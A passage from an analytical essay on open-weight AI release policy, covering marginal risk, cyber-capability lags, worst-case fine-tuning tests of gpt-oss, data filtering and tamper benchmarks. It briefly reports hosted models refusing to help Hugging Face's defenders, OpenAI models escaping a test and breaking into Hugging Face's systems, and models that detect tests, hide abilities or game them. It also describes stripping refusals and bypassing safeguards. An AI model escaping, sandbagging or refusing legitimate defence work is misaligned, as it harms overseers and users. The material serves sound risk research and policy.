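Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may count against their argument, since much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others with access to them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of it.

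Neither side has a proper count of the failures, so the historical record does not settle much. Whatever the record shows, a single developer that disagrees can still publish a dangerous ability even if most others agree to hold it back.

### What delay costs

The main objection to the fifth premise is that delay also causes losses nobody can recover. Sunstein makes this point about drilling for oil in Alaska. If drilling starts five years late, people go without the oil they would have used in those years. In that sense every loss is irreversible, because nobody can go back in time. A precaution can also bring new dangers, as when a country cuts its use of fossil fuels by building nuclear plants.

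Six months without Larch could do serious harm. A security team might have used it to find a flaw before criminals did. A doctor might have adapted it to diagnose a patient who dies in the meantime, and that death would be as permanent as one caused by a toxin.

The reply is that losses from delay should be counted, but they stop growing once the company ends the delay, while the harm from a dangerous published model can continue for years. This is a good reply when the danger is large and the review is short. It doesn't show that waiting is always safer, and a government that ignored deaths caused by delay would underestimate the harm of waiting.

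The speed of a review can matter as much as its accuracy when a model will be useful only briefly, because a delay then takes up more of the model's useful life. If Larch's benefits arrive evenly over five years, a six-month review loses about 2 of them, the figure used in the worked example. If a better model will replace Larch after one year, the same review loses about 10. The perfect review is then worth 8, still more than the 5 from publishing at once, but the fair review is worth −0.8, which is worse than never publishing Larch. With a one-week review, only about 0.4 would be lost.

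Some supporters of mandatory review accept this. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government should be able to keep unsafe models off the market. Sexton admits that developers release new models every few months, while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act, and proposes that any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be reversible as far as possible. The theory of option value supports that proposal, since a refusal that expires leaves open the choice to release the model later, instead of permanently losing its benefits if it is safe.

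Developers can also make waiting less harmful by offering some access during the review. Tse and colleagues argue that hosted services and controlled access for approved researchers preserve many of the benefits of openness. If Larch is already available on the company's own service, many users lose little while reviewers examine the weights. The delay mostly harms people who need the weights themselves, such as a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company.

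## How much a release adds to the risk already there

The harm in the worked example should include only what Larch adds, which researchers call marginal risk. If an attacker can already get the same help from a search engine or another downloadable model, holding Larch back protects nobody. Supporters of open weights often argue that the marginal risk is small, and if they are right, much of the case for review disappears.

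### Six steps for measuring it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. They were responding to studies that found a model could do something alarming and went little further. A language model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, for example, but so could the internet. Borrowing from the way computer security specialists analyze threats, they asked assessors to:

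1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models;
3. establish what already protects people from it;
4. look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk that remains;
5. judge how easily new defenses could deal with the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies and found that six left the analysis of marginal risk incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call them wrong. When they did the analysis themselves, they found a considerable marginal risk from fake nude pictures, because people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws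 as low.

An assessor can also compare the risk of publishing a model with the risk of hosting it. This requires checking how well the hosted model's safeguards work, since people get around those too. The framework covers only risk, so an assessor cannot use it to judge whether a release's benefits outweigh its risks. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of.

The US government used the same idea in July 2024 when it declined to restrict open weights. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. Publishing the weights must increase the risk, large AI models must pose more of it than other technology does, and future releases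 must add to what already published models make possible. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were warranted, or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring and keeping the option to restrict some models later.

NTIA also admitted that waiting for evidence is a problem because most research examines models that are already public, so proof of a serious risk may arrive only after the release that creates it. As one early warning, it suggested tracking how long open models take to match the best hosted ones.

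### The same threat in 2024 and 2026

Estimates of how much a release adds to existing risk can quickly go out of date, as the search for software flaws shows. Attackers ranging from lone criminals to governments could use a model to find a flaw in widely used software and then break in through it.

Much of the risk that attackers would find software flaws already existed in 2024 without open models. Free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs to make it fail, had long been available to attackers. Attackers also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders ran the same tools, paid outsiders to report flaws, and layered their security so that one failure would not expose everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. They also doubted that keeping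 models behind a hosted service would help much, because a request to find flaws looks the same whether it comes from a security team or an attacker. New defenses looked promising because AI could improve fuzzers too, but Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

The answer to the fourth step has changed. In August 2026 Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, and Anthropic tested whether it could write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced complete exploits for Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted access to because it feared misuse, managed 56. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but other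 testers found much the same. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the security firm Irregular recorded its strongest result yet from an open model, which completed three of 13 simulated attacks and refused none.

The fifth step looks worse as well. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, they publish the corrected code before most users receive the update, and anyone who reads the correction can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

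None of this measures actual harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, points out that the attacker must still get people to visit a booby-trapped website. In early October he argued that publishing Mythos in April would have sped up existing trouble more than it changed its nature. Some experts called what followed "Black October". The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* lists reports that a criminal had used AI agents to hack more than 100 companies, and that another hacker's AI tool had targeted hundreds of organizations. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it.

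These attacks count toward the marginal risk of open weights only if the attackers used downloaded models and could not have done as well with hosted ones. This is hard to find out without logs from downloaded copies. The low rating from 2024 no longer fits what open models can do, but nobody has a reliable figure for the harm these models have added.

### A lag of four to seven months

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the delay that NTIA wanted tracked, at least for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds the hosted model that performs about as well as a given open model and counts the months between their release dates.

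AISI's main test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, ranging from beginner to expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model released almost seven months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

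AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer such simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also have no active defenders. AISI did little to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with the comparable Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

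Other estimates are close. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For the newer GLM-5.3, the US standards institute NIST estimated about four months. All these estimates concern hacking, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities.

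Models can improve a lot in a few months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). At that rate, the best hosted models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as models that trail them by four to seven months can. Two models released in April then exceeded the trend.

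### What stopping one release buys

If an equally capable model will be public soon anyway, blocking Larch only delays public access to those capabilities until then. That delay equals AISI's lag only if Larch is as good as the best hosted models. If Larch is only the best open model, the delay may be much shorter. For example, blocking GLM-5.2 in June would have delayed public access to its hacking capabilities by less than two months. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

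Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos hosted delayed attackers for longer. Mythos appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, so attackers without access to Mythos waited about four months for a downloadable model that could write exploits nearly as often.

If a rival will soon publish an equal model, a release adds less benefit as well as less harm. The worked example had benefits of 20 and a one-in-ten chance of harm worth 150. Suppose both would be spread evenly over five years, and a rival will publish an equal model in six months regardless of what the company does. Releasing Larch now then adds only six months of each, which is 2 of benefit and a one-in-ten chance of 15 of harm. Publishing at once is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A perfect review that takes a month is worth 1.5, before subtracting the reviewers' pay, because a safe Larch would still reach users five months before the rival's model.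 A review longer than about four months would be worth less than publishing at once. A fast review can therefore still be worthwhile when a rival is close behind, but a slow one may not be.

The example spreads the harm evenly over time, which may understate how much the first months matter. Attackers can do the most damage before defenders have prepared, and AISI describes the lag before downloadable models catch up with hosted ones as preparation time. Defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers get a downloadable model that finds the same ones. Microsoft issued its largest-ever software update in October 2026, covering more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Anthropic's Claude.

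But a fix helps only after users install it. On October 20 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, announced that they would fix two serious flaws that researchers had turned into an attack using AI, and they released the fixes the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety, the internet company Cloudflare then detected millions of attempts to use the flaws. A few months may be plenty of time for a large software company to install fixes, but far too little for a hospital running old machines.

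The time would allow less preparation against biological weapons, since developing and distributing a vaccine can take years. Defenders could not finish that work in half a year, though that long without the danger is still worth something.

### The letter and the reply

Kimi K3 came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government considered sanctions against Chinese developers. On July 24, 2026, a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by August 3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on July 27. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently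 capable model, open or hosted.

Both sides have money at stake. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* notes that Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, that Meta and Mistral publish models, and that the venture capital firms among the signatories fund start-ups that cannot afford the best hosted models. Anthropic sells access to hosted models. Its critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect that business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese models would shield US companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal. A testing rule could also help Anthropic if developers of open models found the tests harder to pass. OpenAI and Google signed the letter although their best models are hosted, so commercial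 interest does not fully predict who took which side.

The main factual dispute is whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those the attackers use. Their best example came that same week, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading hosted models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to process the evidence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the Chinese model as GLM-5.2.

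That is good evidence for having some capable open model available, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable ones, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best hosted models and Hugging Face mainly needed one that would carry out its requests. Hosted services could meet part of this need by verifying defenders and relaxing safeguards for them. Defenders who can use the best hosted models already have better tools than anyone relying on downloaded models, and publishing the hosted models would end this advantage.

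Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defense would take years. On hacking, The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The balance probably differs by threat and by defender. Software companies can use the same models as attackers to find flaws in their code before selling it, but nobody can find and fix a population's weakness to a new virus in the same way.

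The signatories also argue that openness improves safeguards, because more people can examine a model and find its faults. Researchers need weights for some of this work, including some of AISI's own. But their findings can protect only future models and users willing to update, not copies already stripped of their safeguards. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, though he mentions research that might make open models safer, some of it by Anthropic.

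There is less disagreement about concentration of power. The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few hosted models would weaken competition and create single points of failure. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips, which Nvidia dominates. Making every small developer pay for a review could worsen concentration, which is a reason to exempt less capable models, as Amodei suggests. The signatories welcome rigorous evaluation and oppose a ban, but they don't say whether a short compulsory test before release would count as a premature restriction.

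### Whether the release just happens somewhere else

The letter also warns that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". The important releases, GLM-5.2, V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, already come from Chinese companies, so a US law binding only US developers would not have delayed any of them. That seriously limits what a national review could achieve, but it does not show that review moves releases abroad. The letter gives no example of a developer that moved, and these companies published their models while the US government had no power to stop American developers from doing the same.

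A reviewer can avoid much of the problem by judging each release by its marginal risk. Suppose Larch is an American model and a Chinese model with the same abilities is already available. Blocking Larch would do almost nothing for safety and would send its users to the Chinese model, so the reviewer should approve it quickly. If Larch is much more capable than every downloadable model, blocking it would keep its additional abilities from attackers until a foreign developer caught up. The warning applies most strongly to a rule that treats these two cases alike.

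Review can also happen abroad. Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, but Anthropic still bypassed the published model's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China's government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since they would threaten China too. Until then, a country that reviews only its own developers can delay the spread of an ability only if they would have been the first to publish it.

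### When the baseline keeps moving

If a reviewer compares each release with the models already public, each new release makes the next one easier to approve. Suppose the reviewer approves any model that adds no more than 5 units of expected harm. Twelve approvals could add 60 units, although the reviewer would have refused a single release that added that much.

Open models have recently improved in steps like these. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten tries. On the Chrome test, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 produced no complete exploit for any of 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 followed within weeks and produced complete exploits in about 12 percent of Anthropic's attempts. That last step was large enough for a careful reviewer to notice, but a reviewer who compared GLM-5.3 only with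 K3 would still have missed how much open models had improved since June.

NTIA's third condition uses this kind of comparison with a changing baseline, but NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The next developer can point to the new model as part of the baseline, and a second model with the same dangerous ability can make that ability cheaper or easier to obtain.

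One remedy is to compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as what the public could download in January 2026. This would show the total increase in risk, but it would also block models that add nothing to what people can already do, and blocking them would not recall the earlier ones. A reviewer could instead measure both what each release adds now and what all releases since a fixed date have added together. If the total passed a limit, the reviewer would reject any model that added to it, however slightly, but still approve models that added nothing.

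The right comparison also depends on how much the decision-maker controls. A company deciding whether to release Larch cannot stop its rivals, so it can reasonably ask what changes if it alone holds back. A government writing a rule for many companies should compare which models would become public with and without the rule. Otherwise, two companies could each justify publishing by saying the other was about to, even though a rule covering both would have stopped them.

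## What tests before release can and cannot show

Reviewing a model before release is worthwhile only if the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Suppose the company asks the finished Larch 500 questions about nerve agents, and Larch refuses every one. This is good news if the company plans to keep Larch hosted, because users will get the same model that it tested. But the result is very little use if the company plans to publish the weights, because anyone able to fine-tune Larch can train it to stop refusing, and the test didn't measure how much help Larch could then give.

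In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize developers of earlier open-weight models for reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, even though determined attackers would not use the model in that form.

### Testing what an attacker could make

In a worst-case test, the tester acts as an attacker, modifying the model to make it as dangerous as possible and then measuring how well it performs tasks that matter for causing harm. Tse and colleagues consider this test necessary before any release of weights.

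To conclude from such a test that Larch is safe to publish, the company has to believe that it tried at least as hard as any likely attacker. It also needs a standard to compare the score with, such as a fixed level of ability that it considers too dangerous or the abilities of models that people can already download. Larch should score far enough below that standard to allow for mistakes in the test and for better methods of attack in the future.

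Researchers disagree about what the score represents. Tse and colleagues say simulated tampering can give a tighter upper bound on what someone could extract from a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Ignorance* that tests like theirs can give only a lower bound on the worst case, because a different attack might work better. They are right about attackers in general. But if the tester has far more money and skill than a particular attacker, the tester's result is a reasonable upper bound on what that attacker could do alone, at least with current methods.

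### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues surveyed leading open-weight models and knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe the company's test. They wanted to know how capable gpt-oss-120b could become at biology and hacking, and whether releasing it would advance what open models could do. They left out AI that improves itself, the other severe risk OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the level of concern.

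The researchers imagined the attacker as a skilled team that had specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to produce a version that almost never refused. They then trained one version further on biology and web browsing, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They did not release any of these versions.

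OpenAI's "High" level in biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below that level. If the modified model was no better than o3, it was presumably below the level too. To estimate marginal risk, they also tested three downloadable models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

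The table gives the results of the four main biology tests for the modified gpt-oss. The expert scores for the last three come from OpenAI's model card.

| What the test measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three | Above their score of about 20% |
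| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above a strong expert's 63%, below the experts' combined 80% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Below a strong expert's 36.4% |

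The modification mattered on the first test, where the version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts. The modified model fell short of expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser.

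Training made much less difference to hacking. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it still trailed o3. On five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without help. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

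OpenAI researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This finding, along with other evidence, contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The conclusion about marginal risk depended partly on timing. According to the model card, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss was generally better. Moonshot and Alibaba then released their models during the testing, which closed most of the gap. If OpenAI had decided a few weeks earlier, the same scores would have implied a larger marginal risk.

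The comparison was also uneven because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the three rival models. They therefore underestimated what attackers could already do with the rivals and overestimated how much gpt-oss added, which is the safer direction for an error. But they probably underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss itself could become, because they had fairly little specialist data, used simple tools, and included no previously unknown flaws in real software among their hacking puzzles.

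Three outside reviewers examined the method before release: SecureBio, the AI evaluation organization METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft and had an hour to question its authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For example, it added the test on unpublished laboratory procedures, because a model might have seen the published ones during training. It declined to rerun every test with more elaborate tools because it expected little gain.

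The study is good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025, and other developers can follow its method. It is not evidence that later open models are safe. GLM-5.3, for example, could write complete browser exploits a year later.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much protection a developer gets from filtering dangerous material out of training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text and the others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

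Their filter searched every document for suspicious terms. In one version, a small AI model then checked some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the total. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

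Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on roughly 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, in up to 10,000 steps. (At each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights change slightly.) The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A hospital that adapts Larch to read scans could therefore weaken added safeguards of this kind without meaning to.

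The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A user could do something similar by connecting a filtered Larch to a search engine. One added safeguard made the models worse at using supplied information, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and supplied text.

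O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model might add little. This argument is weaker if the person is a novice who cannot understand the paper. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical answers better than novices do, and that models with specialist knowledge may likewise search better than models without it. They know of no direct test of whether large models without this knowledge are worse at using a search engine.

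The models in this study were also small and weak, and the people who built the defense designed the attacks on it. They published the models, so others can try stronger attacks. Even 10,000 steps takes little computing, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Suitable text may be harder to obtain. The materials used in this study cost more than $200,000 to create, according to their developers, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much the difficulty of getting this text would slow a serious attacker.

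Results from other filters have been mixed. OpenAI removed some hazardous text from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn from many sources. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear whether a filter can remove the hacking knowledge that attackers need without also removing what defenders need.

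### Safeguards added after training

Safeguards that developers add after training have done much worse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defenses, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result, provided that the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied with unsafe requests.

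At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74, including the five with special defenses. Most of the models were small, with at most eight billion weights. The researchers studied refusals, so their results don't show that data filtering fails or that the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

Trying many settings matters because a defense can withstand the attacks its inventors chose but fail against slightly different ones. Casper and colleagues find that inventors often report that their defenses withstand training on thousands of harmful examples, but that even the best defenses of the same kinds last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A reviewer should therefore give almost no weight to Larch's training to refuse, and should be cautious about any claim of tamper resistance that only the developer has tested.

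Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, four of them about tampering tests:

- Researchers have no common framework that covers the full range of attacks, so it is hard to compare their results.
- They do not know which modifications a worst-case estimate should include. Most studies use fine-tuning, though people can also change a model by compressing it or merging it with another.
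- They cannot try every version of every attack, and do not yet know which ones they can safely skip.
- They have no affordable way to test the thousands of modified models already in circulation.

### Where the errors come from

Tests can miss a danger or flag a safe model as dangerous, and the worked example allowed for both errors.

**Weak attempts to draw out a model's ability** cause testers to miss dangers. If the company gives Larch ten minutes and basic tools, it may conclude that Larch cannot do something an attacker could get it to do in a day. Zhang describes AISI research in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could produce more text while working, so earlier tests that allowed less text had underestimated them. OpenAI reduced this error for gpt-oss by trying several other ways to improve its hacking, none of which added more than four percentage points. Weak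 attempts can also cause false alarms about marginal risk if testers push the new model harder than the models they compare it with.

Tests before release can also miss dangers that come from tools and training methods invented afterward, and no amount of effort before release can rule these dangers out. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that light fine-tuning and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable than advertised. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any material change in the tools a model can use. If the model's weights are already public, a failed retest can serve only as a warning.

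**Models that behave differently when tested.** According to Tse and colleagues, leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test, or hides what it can do, leads testers to miss a danger. Fine-tuning probably makes an ability harder to hide, because the training rewards the model for succeeding. A model that exploits a loophole can cause a false alarm by scoring high without having the skill. During the gpt-oss hacking tests, for example, a model with a browser could have looked up published solutions. Wallace and colleagues blocked the sites that carried them and saw no cheating.

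**Benchmarks that do not predict real harm.** A benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, can overstate or understate a model's danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original version of their multiple-choice biology test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A model could therefore look knowledgeable by using answer length, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Hossain and colleagues found another false alarm. When they removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models complied with unsafe requests but might no longer have been competent enough to help.

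Benchmarks miss dangers when they leave out something that matters to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues note that their scores did not capture how easy a model is to run or how often it makes things up.

Experiments with people give stronger evidence of real help than a model's own quiz score, because they show what people can do with the model. Zhang describes a 2026 trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions, some with several leading AI models and others with only internet search. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. But answering questions is much easier than growing and handling a virus, so the trial cannot show how many of those novices could have made a weapon.

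A test misses dangers if its designers assume an attacker weaker than the real one, and raises false alarms if they assume one who is unrealistically strong. Many developers leave this assumption vague. Zhang examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", often without definitions. Some policies did not describe an attacker at all.

Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organization, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. One example is a radicalized microbiology graduate who works alone in a shared university laboratory and has less than $1,000 and several months. Another is a group of five criminals who have good AI skills, $50,000 to $1 million and less than a week, but know little about their target.

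These attackers require different tests. The microbiologist already knows the basic science, so a quiz would reveal little about how much Larch could help him. A better test would give trained biologists a long planning task. The criminals lack knowledge of their target, so the company should test whether Larch can supply it quickly. If the company used the same quiz for both, it could overestimate the danger from the microbiologist and miss the planning help he needs.

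The taxonomy makes a tester's assumptions visible, but it can't show which attackers will appear. It also describes attackers one at a time, although the microbiologist could download a model that a richer group had modified. It therefore makes sense to assume a strong attacker when testing the model's abilities, as OpenAI did. When assessing the laboratory work that follows, the tester should assume the resources of whoever would do it.

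Chance also affects all these tests. Some scores in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several percentage points wide, so a small gap between two models' scores may not reflect a real difference between the models.

### Deciding with an imperfect test

Some critics conclude that tests cannot justify clearing a model for release. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". He does not expect more investment to solve this soon. Zhang reports that in the same month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction.

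Tests are also a weak basis for a ban. Most biology benchmarks substitute harmless questions for dangerous work, and a high score doesn't prove that the model would help anyone cause harm. Together, the two objections imply that no result from testing Larch would be decisive.

The company has to decide whether to publish even when tests are inconclusive, and an uncertain estimate can still improve its decision. In the worked example, Larch had a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, and a fair review caught 60 percent of dangerous models and wrongly stopped 20 percent of safe ones. If Larch passes that review, the chance that it is dangerous falls to one in 19. If it fails, the chance rises to one in four. Neither result is conclusive, and three quarters of the models that fail are safe. But with benefits of 20 and possible harm of 150, publishing is worth about 12 after a pass and −17.5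 after a failure, so the company should publish only if Larch passes.

This reply works less well for the most extreme harms. If a dangerous Larch would do harm worth more than 380, passing the fair review would not justify publishing it. If the harm were 1,000, a review that still stopped 20 percent of safe models would have to catch at least 85 percent of dangerous ones for a pass to justify publishing. Krueger's objection is therefore strongest for harms like a pandemic, where even a small remaining chance of danger is too high.

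How far a model falls short of the standard also matters. In the gpt-oss study, no model could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided, so a moderate error in the hacking tests would probably not have changed the conclusion. In biology, the modified model scored close to o3 on several tests and beat experts on one, which left less room for error. A useful test report includes this margin, the attacker's assumed budget, the methods tried and the date. Tse and colleagues add that estimates for open-weight models should carry wider uncertainty than those for hosted ones, because so much depends on whether the safeguards last.

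Nobody has figures for real tests equivalent to the example's 60 and 20 percent. To measure them, researchers would need many models already known to be dangerous or safe. For the gravest risks, they could learn that a model was dangerous only from the kind of disaster the test is meant to prevent.

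## How developers decide whether to publish weights

Developers have to rely on tests whose accuracy nobody has measured when they decide whether to publish a model's weights. They can limit the harm from a mistake through staged release, in which they widen access to the model in steps and check after each step what people do with it.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use the language model to mass-produce fake news and spam. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs. In February OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million weights, and larger ones followed in May and August. It published the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had trained and published their own model of the same size.

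OpenAI learned from these stages about weaker models than the one it was most worried about. Nobody could recall the smaller versions either. Z.AI used the same model in every stage of its GLM-5.3 release in August 2026, and could have withdrawn it at any point before publishing the weights.

The company could learn something different from each stage of Larch's release. Security specialists could test how much information about nerve agents Larch provides when its filters are off. A few months of hosting would show what the public asks for and which tricks get past the refusals. The company could then let a few approved laboratories download the weights, fine-tune them and report what the modified versions can do. This last stage would teach the company the most about open release, but it would also be the riskiest, because any laboratory could leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA.

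None of this helps if the company will publish Larch whatever it learns, so before each stage it should write down which results would stop it from going on to the next.

### DeepSeek's two approvals and three tiers

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, set out conditions of this kind on December 3, 2026, in a 12-page summary of its risk policy. The company distributes models through a hosted service and as downloadable weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that each route needs its own approval, so a model approved for hosting still needs separate approval before its weights can be released.

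The company assesses four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological hazards;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale;
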